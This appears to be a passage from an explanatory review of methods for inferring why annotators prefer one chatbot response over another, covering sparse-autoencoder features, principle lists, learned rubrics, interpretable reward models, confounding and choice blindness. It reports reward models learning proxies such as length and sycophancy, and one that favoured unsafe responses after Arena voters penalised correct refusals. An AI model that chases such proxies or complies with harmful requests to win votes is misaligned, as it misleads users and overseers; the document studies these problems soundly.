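The method uses the votes only after the features have been named. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates how it affects the odds of winning when the responses are equally long. Each regression includes only one feature and length, so two overlapping features can both appear to explain the same preference. This seems to be a limited problem for the strongest features. When the researchers put the top ten features for each of five datasets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 still had a significant effect.

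### What a dataset can measure

The features from the first stage describe what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences that annotators had a chance to express a view on. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict the annotators' choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences a dataset can measure depend on where its responses come from. Both gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend practical steps or a change of mindset.

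A developer can run this check before paying for any annotations. If the responses don't differ on the qualities that matter, the developer can generate new ones.

### What annotators expressed

The researchers studied seven datasets after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much people value correctness.

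The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the features predict choices. It is the chance that a method gives A a higher predicted probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across the five datasets in this comparison, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766.

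| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The features therefore summarise the Arena votes well but the HH-RLHF choices badly. Much of the shortfall on HH-RLHF came from the embeddings rather than the autoencoder, because even a regression on all 1,536 embedding values reached only 0.647.

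The largest effect in Arena was against refusals. Response A's win rate was 31 percentage points lower when A refused than when B did. With the sides shuffled and lengths equal, a refusing response therefore wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival about 65.5%. The refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs. In the strongest examples, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Arena voters also favoured headings, lists and bold text, by 19 points.

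To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same set of features in 10,000 pairs from each. Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena users preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets could learn a compromise that suits none of them.

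The annotators had different tasks, so the conflicts don't necessarily mean that they have different values. In about half of HH-RLHF, people tried to provoke harmful responses, and the dataset records the less harmful response in each pair as preferred. Arena visitors request things they want and vote on the responses, so someone who asks for an explicit story will probably dislike a refusal.

A feature's name can also suggest the wrong reason for a preference. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse than their rivals, even though 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left. The annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice. In the examples, people had asked for help with a formal outfit or a first website, and the rejected responses brought up renting clothes or renewable-powered web hosting. A reward model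 trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability in answers to people who had asked about it.

### Checking the features against people's explanations

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

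Corrected for chance in the same way as annotator agreement, the score is (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 41% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The test also ignored direction, so if an annotator praised a response for discussing AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The result is good evidence that the features capture differences people notice and mention, but it doesn't show whether the method gets the direction of each person's preference right.

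The researchers also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking ten criteria from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 criteria, 43 significantly predicted choices after controlling for length and for one another, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. Inverse Constitutional AI produced more general criteria, such as answering directly with specifics, and missed the Arena voters' dislike of refusals. Its ranking rule may be part of the reason, since a strong preference that matters in only 16% of pairs can rank below a weak one that applies to almost all of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, both methods had eight significant criteria. When the researchers put both sets of criteria into one regression, all eight from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, compared with four from the newer method.

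### Where annotators differ

Because Community Alignment identifies its annotators, the researchers could also estimate how much each preference varies from person to person. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or lists. On average, annotators preferred lists, with a coefficient of −0.37 for paragraphs, but the coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.42 across people. The researchers estimated that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, which is close to the share expected if the coefficients follow a normal distribution.

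Adjusting this one coefficient for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1 points. The improvement is small, but the adjustment lets a developer adapt to someone's taste in formatting without also adapting to their politics.

### Changing the votes

Once researchers know which pairs activate a feature, they can edit those pairs. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They then trained a reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

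Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects didn't change significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the reward model trained on the original votes had learned to favour unsafe responses. The edited version still scored far below several reward models trained on other data, which score above 90% on the same questions.

The same edit raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 points, moving it above Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, far more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. The edited leaderboard combines voters' preferences on most prompts with the researchers' judgement on 1,000 of them, and a publisher that did this should say so and show both versions.

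### The same method applied to model judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used sparse autoencoders to compare people's preferences with those of the model judges GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On 27,734 pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, 18 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the check. Principal component analysis, an older technique, produced only four such features.

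They also found that more readable features predicted the judges' choices less well. The autoencoder's features had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features taken from inside a neural network trained to predict those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a description that passed. A list of accurate, readable criteria can therefore omit much of what drives a judge's choices.

All three models favoured responses built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Claude and GPT-5.1 were also about six points less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled harmful requests.

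The results for legal and academic advice on Reddit need more caution. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. It may have chosen the comments users liked less because it favoured longer and more formal ones. But accidentally swapped labels would produce the same pattern, so the labels are worth checking before anyone relies on these reversals.

### Learning to write a rubric

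A single list of criteria may be too general for long reports on very different subjects. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write a rubric for each research question. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, made 5,651 comparisons between AI-written reports. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

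The rubric writer sees only the question. It lists 7 to 20 criteria and gives each a weight. Another language model then scores both reports on every criterion, and the weighted average gives each report a total:

total = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

The rubric earns a reward of +1 if the report the experts preferred gets the higher total, and −1 otherwise. The writer produces several rubrics for each question, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that earn more reward. In the final version, another model also rewards rubrics for being clear and comprehensive, and badly formatted rubrics lose a point.

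The table gives the share of test pairs in which each method favoured the experts' choice:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained writer, rewarded only for quality | 61.5% |
| Trained writer, rewarded only for matching experts | 64.8% |
| Trained writer, with both rewards | 65.7% |

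The test set contained about 570 pairs, so the best result has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gap between the last two rows is only five pairs. The improvement from using human preferences at all is more convincing, because it also appeared with a smaller model.

The rubrics were also useful for training. A research agent trained with them scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's rubrics. But that benchmark uses model judges, so the higher score doesn't show that people would prefer the agent's reports.

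A successful rubric also doesn't show why the experts preferred a report, because the reward depends only on which report has the higher total. Suppose the preferred report scores higher only because of its sourcing. The rubric gets the full reward even if the experts ignored the sources and chose the report for its clear conclusion.

### Does human agreement limit accuracy?

Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs they both judged. Lv and colleagues call this a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels, which would make 65.7% close to the best possible result. They conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

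But the test labels are majority votes of three experts, which are more reliable than one expert's answer. How much more depends on the cause of the disagreement. Two extreme explanations both produce 71.4% agreement:

- Every pair has a favourite, and each expert independently picks it 82.7% of the time. A majority of three then picks it 92% of the time, so a model that always chose the favourite would score 92%.
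- The experts all agree on 42.8% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. A model could get all of the first group right but only half of the second, for a total of 71.4%.

If the experts vote independently, every other possibility lies between these two, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement between two experts. For this study, the ceiling is between 71% and 92%, and the rubric writer may have a lot of room to improve.

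Three votes per pair can't narrow that range, because under both explanations all three experts would agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% in the study. A fourth vote would help, because the experts would split two against two on 12% of pairs under the first explanation and 21% under the second. The researchers could also have checked whether the model's errors were mostly on pairs where the experts disagreed.

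Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue the general point in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly distinguishes how often annotators agree with each other, which researchers can observe, from how often annotators give the true label, which researchers can't observe. Preferences may have no true label, but the distinction still applies if the target is the response most people would choose.

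### Reward models with readable features

The methods so far explain a set of choices from the outside. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the readable features inside the reward model. Their system, SARM, places a sparse autoencoder's encoder halfway through a language model and discards the later layers. The score is then a simple sum:

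score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …

Each z is a feature's activation and each w is its weight. The version built from Llama 3 8B has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active for any one response. The autoencoder first learns its features from ordinary text. The researchers then fix the encoder and train the weights and the earlier layers on 80,000 preference pairs with the standard Bradley–Terry method.

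GPT-4o named the features based on text that activated them. Features named for calculation and programming, or for ethical considerations, had positive weights, while those named for offensive language and harmful advice had negative weights. But some names are doubtful. The published examples for "ethical considerations" include a standard offer to answer further questions, so the feature may partly respond to polite endings.

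Because the score is a sum, changing a feature's weight can affect only the responses in which that feature is active. The researchers used this to test the feature most strongly associated with safe responses. When they multiplied its weight by a constant, scores rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and hardly changed elsewhere, which shows that the feature is active mainly where they intended.

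SARM's readable design didn't reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a larger ordinary reward model from the Skywork series. Its score fell to 68.4% when a random encoder replaced the trained one. The later Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs scored 84.1%, so a large, carefully selected dataset still made more difference than the readable design.

SARM can explain why a reward model gave a response its score, but annotators may have chosen that response for another reason. Suppose Maria always picks the more accurate summary, and the accurate summaries in the dataset usually contain more numbers. A reward model could learn to reward numbers, and changing the weight on numbers would then change its scores as expected. The explanation "it rewards numbers" would be correct for the model but not for Maria, who would reject a summary full of invented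 numbers.

The two kinds of explanation have different uses. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn any feature that correlates with winning, whether or not it influenced the annotators. A developer who wants to predict what a chatbot will learn from Maria's choices therefore needs to know about the figures, even though Maria doesn't care about them.

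## Whether the inferred criteria are the real reasons

The claim "annotators chose these summaries because they contain more numbers" could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **The criterion predicts choices.** Knowing which summary has more numbers helps an analyst guess which one an annotator will pick. The analyst can test this on choices left out of the analysis.
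- **The criterion causes choices.** Adding numbers to a summary, and changing nothing else, makes annotators pick it more often. Testing this takes an experiment.
- **The annotator recognises the criterion as a reason.** Maria would say that numbers count in a summary's favour. A researcher has to ask her, without suggesting the answer.

A criterion can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A response's position on the screen can cause a rater to choose it, though few people would call that a reason. A rater may sincerely care about accuracy, but if both responses in every pair are equally accurate, accuracy won't predict any of their choices.

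### A list of principles is not yet a rule

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a principle list from Inverse Constitutional AI explains by itself. The paper divides the method into three roles. A discoverer model proposes principles from people's choices, a labelling model applies each principle to each pair, and an executor makes the final choice.

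The executor matters because principles conflict. If one principle favours response A for brevity and another favours B for detail, the list doesn't determine which should win. A majority vote picks the response with more of the labelling model's verdicts. A priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate in the training data. A model judge reads the whole list and can weigh the principles in any way.

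Clifford and colleagues tested these executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six small or older language models, for a total of 18 combinations. Each list had 30 principles. They also tried a refined method that discards weak candidate principles early and has the discoverer rewrite mediocre ones after seeing pairs those principles got wrong.

| Average on test pairs | Original principles | Refined principles |
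| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy of the priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Agreement between judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the judge's choice differed from the majority vote on more than a quarter of pairs. Refining the principles raised agreement between the two by five points but raised the judge's accuracy by only one.

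The refined principles may also leave more of the judgement to the model that applies them. One of them is to choose the answer with the most correct and complete information, unless too much detail obscures accuracy. This applies to far more pairs than a rule about hashtags, but it is close to telling the model to choose the better answer.

The comparison didn't include a judge without a list of principles, so the 65.5% doesn't show how much the principles contributed. In the earlier AlpacaEval test by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o matched more of the majority choices without a list than with one. The majority vote is better evidence because it uses only the verdicts on separate principles.

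Many of the original principles were also too narrow to test. In one AlpacaEval list, the median principle applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The principles in that list averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on new ones, as we would expect if many had been right on a couple of pairs by luck.

### Why different lists fit equally well

On PRISM, a list of criteria from DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7% of the test choices and one from GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their accuracy was similar, but the lists have little in common. DeepSeek's includes understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's includes inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow.

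Two lists of criteria can be equally accurate and still lead to different choices. If each is right on 66% of pairs, they could agree on every pair or on as few as 32%. Two lists can also make the same choices for different reasons, because good qualities tend to occur together. For example, a response that shows understanding may also invite the user to say more, so a principle favoring either quality would pick it. And when a model judge applies the lists, its own preferences can decide the pairs that both lists leave open.

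Different models can also interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 original principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model repeated the task. For refined principles, agreement between models was 73.0%.

Much of this gap came from the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with the others on only 65% to 67% of the original principles' verdicts. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80%, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. Principles may therefore transfer better between capable models than they do on average, though each of these figures has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points.

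### When one criterion stands in for another

Suppose Maria judges 100 pairs of responses and always picks the more accurate one. In 80 pairs, the more accurate response is also the longer one. The rule "choose the longer response" then matches 80 of her 100 choices, although she pays no attention to length. In a new set where the longer response is more accurate in only 30 of 100 pairs, the same rule would match 30 of her choices. This problem is called confounding. An analysis of the first set could attribute the effect of accuracy to length because the two usually occur together.

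If the analyst knows which response is more accurate in every pair, they can spot the mistake from the 20 exceptions, because Maria picks the shorter response in all of them. But suppose the analyst relies on a fact-checking program that misidentifies the more accurate response in 20% of pairs, regardless of which response is longer.

| Program's verdict | Pairs | Maria picks the longer response |
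| --- | --- | --- |
| The longer response is more accurate | 68 | 64 |
| The shorter response is more accurate | 32 | 16 |

A logistic regression on these results would give length exactly the same weight as the program's verdict, because each predicts true accuracy correctly 80% of the time. Including accuracy in the regression therefore doesn't remove the confounding unless accuracy is measured well.

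Real estimates have the same weakness. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a response scored 10 out of 10 for accuracy beats an otherwise similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time, while a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time. If the accuracy scores contain errors, part of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for accuracy that the scores don't capture.

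*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which a correlation in preference data shows a cause. One condition is that people's tastes are unrelated to which prompts and responses they judge. This fails when people write their own prompts, as Arena's visitors do. For example, doctors may ask more specialised questions than other people and also like technical answers more. Technical language would then appear to help in the votes on medical prompts, even if other people asking the same questions would dislike it.

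Another condition is that every combination of the relevant attributes must be possible, such as an answer that is both complete and short.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied how correlated attributes affect reward models, using responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial choices with a rule that weighted following instructions three times as heavily as truthfulness, then trained reward models on the text and the choices, without the scores. They tested the models on responses whose two scores were negatively correlated. Models trained on data with uncorrelated scores were right 64.5% of the time. When the correlation in training was 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy fell to 59.7%. Those models were still right 67.8% of the time on new pairs that resembled their training data, so an ordinary test would not have revealed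 the problem.

In a second experiment, they trained reward models for two kinds of user, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When the training data paired each kind of user only with their own kind of prompt, accuracy on the swapped pairings was just below 55%. A model designed to ignore the link between users and prompts did better, but only if the training data included some swapped pairings.

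### Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest remedy is matching, which means comparing only responses that are alike except for the criterion being tested. An analyst could test the effect of numbers using pairs of equal length and accuracy. But the responses may still differ in ways nobody measured.

A researcher can instead ask a language model to rewrite a response so that only one attribute changes. The difficulty is that language models also tidy up other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They tested reward models rather than people, and one of their film reviews shows how the method works:

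| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The researchers asked the language model to change only the first letter, but it also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across many reviews, as the researchers added more typing errors to those that started with vowels, comparing the two rewrites kept giving an effect near zero, but comparing the original with the first rewrite gave an increasingly wrong answer.

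When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses had suggested.

The correction works if the side effects are similar in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whatever the attribute. This is plausible for spelling but less so for length. A longer version has to add something, such as useful facts or padding, so the "effect of length" depends on the rewriting model's instructions.

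Annotators could also judge rewritten pairs, as long as both versions are rewrites, so that neither is more polished. Yang and colleagues did something similar with their legal answers. When they made the weaker answer longer than the stronger one, the stronger one lost its majority.

Developers also use rewrites in training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes having a language model worsen one quality of an answer while changing as little else as possible, and notes that the results are approximate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy more than people did. Extra training on contrasting examples reduced the mismatch without harming the models' overall performance.

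Randomisation can deal with attributes and annotators together. A developer could randomly choose which responses the model is instructed to include an example in, much as conjoint experiments randomise the features of a policy, and could also assign prompts to annotators at random, so that doctors no longer judge most of the medical questions. The experiment would measure the effect of the instruction, including any other changes it caused in the response.

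### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking annotators for their reasons may not show whether an inferred criterion is right, because people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a demonstration that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. People chose between four identical pairs of stockings, and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences between the stockings that did not exist.

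In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. In most of the others, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a detection rate of 16.9% for a computer version of the experiment in Singapore.

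Wu tested choice blindness in preference annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. They reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice such swaps and say nothing. They ran two computer experiments with eight swaps per person, then told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the altered pairs.

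| Study | Material | Reported at the time | Reported then or identified later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | – |
| Singapore study | Faces | 16.9% | – |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces | 59.8% | 71.7% |
| Wu | Chatbot responses | 9.0% | – |

Participants later identified about 65% of the swaps they had not reported. Some of these identifications were probably lucky guesses, especially with the faces, where people also mistook 9% of the unaltered pairs for swaps. But their pupils also widened after unreported swaps, which suggests surprise. Many said they had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

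This is a strong objection to the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it does little to make their written reasons more trustworthy. In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never reported a swap said they had given reasons for the wrong picture. We can't use such reasons to explain the original choice, whether the person was fooled or just going along with the experiment.

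The swaps don't establish Wu's conclusion that preference labels themselves may be unreliable, because the participants had already made their choices when the swaps took place, and ordinary annotation doesn't involve swaps. The experiment is better evidence about explanations, though the results are mixed. In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), the justification described the response the person had rejected. In 69 it matched the response they had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Language models sorted the justifications, with a manual check afterward.

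The preferences in Wu's experiment may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. In the Grassi and Singapore studies, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been more certain of their choice.

Other experiments suggest that people know a good deal about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each. The average correlation between these weights and the ones that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70, according to *Parental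 rights or parental wrongs*. These were controlled choices, though, whereas an annotator comparing two pages of text first has to notice what the attributes are.

### Reasons and the features behind them

A stated reason and an inferred criterion can differ without either being wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people rated in PRISM. Length was the feature most strongly related to the ratings, although the survey never asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote it. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative.

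The reasons participants gave were associated with these perceptions. Those who rated a response as very factual also tended to say they had chosen it for its factuality, with a standardised association of 0.55. The associations between reasons and measured features of the text were below 0.05. Participants gave their ratings and reasons together at the end of a conversation, so part of the 0.55 may come from wanting their answers to be consistent.

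An analyst who infers "length" and an annotator who says "informative" may therefore be describing two steps of the same process, in which length makes a response seem informative and the annotator chooses it for that reason. To learn whether she wants information or is just impressed by length, a researcher could show her a version padded with empty sentences.

For the same reason, the match that Movva and colleagues found between their features and people's explanations is evidence that people recognize the features, but not that the features caused their preferences.

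People's specific requests predicted how much weight they gave length better than their general priorities did. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. How people ranked broad qualities such as factuality and creativity had no detectable relationship with that weight. The size of the relationship between requests and weight is uncertain because the software that searched the feedback found only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers.

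### How unreliable answers distort the criteria

Random mistakes make every criterion look weaker than it is, just as answers from people with no opinion shrink a response's lead. If a share e of the answers are reversed at random, then

observed win rate = 50% + (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 50%)

The criterion's direction stays the same as long as fewer than half of the answers are reversed.

Careless answers shrink the Bradley–Terry weights of strong criteria the most. If 10% of answers are reversed, a true win rate of 95% becomes 86%, and the weight falls from 2.94 to 1.82, a loss of 38%. A true win rate of 60% becomes 58%, and the weight falls by only 20%. An annotator's main criterion can therefore look closer in importance to her minor ones than it is.

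Wu's training experiments show that little of this appears in a reward model's accuracy. Reversing 10% of the training labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses fell much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the small model and about 33% for a larger one.

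The small model also relied more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, the choices contained no information, yet the scores still tended to follow length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. An analyst who inferred annotators' criteria from that reward model would report a preference for length that was not in its training labels.

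A bias that annotators share looks like a criterion in the data. Suppose that 20% of annotators pick the longer response whenever they can't decide, and the rest choose at random. The longer response then wins 60% of the close contests, as it would if everyone slightly preferred longer responses. Length would predict new choices and also pass a causal test, because padding a response would win it more votes.

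If a fifth of annotators produced the entire preference for longer responses, estimating the effect for each person would reveal this. It wouldn't show whether those annotators value length or use it as a shortcut for judging quality. A researcher could ask them, or give them more time and tools for checking facts and see whether the preference shrinks.

### Checks to run

These checks start with the cheapest:

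1. Add a criterion that can't matter, such as whether the response starts with a vowel. If the method reports an effect, something is wrong with the method or the data.
2. Test the principle list on new pairs, and compare it with no list and with a list from an unrelated dataset. Only the improvement over both can be credited to the principles.
3. Apply the list with at least two labelling models and two executors, one of which simply counts verdicts. Have people check a sample of the verdicts.
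4. Look for pairs in which rival criteria point in opposite directions, such as a longer but less accurate response. If there are only a few, collect more before deciding between the criteria.
5. Repeat some questions with the positions swapped, and estimate the strongest criteria separately for each person who has answered enough questions.
6. Ask annotators for their reasons before showing them any candidates. Later, show each person the criteria inferred from their choices, mixed with criteria inferred from other people's, and ask which ones they recognise.
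7. Have people judge pairs of rewrites that differ in one attribute. If the attribute raises the win rate from 50% to 60%, about 200 independent judgements give an 80% chance of detecting it.
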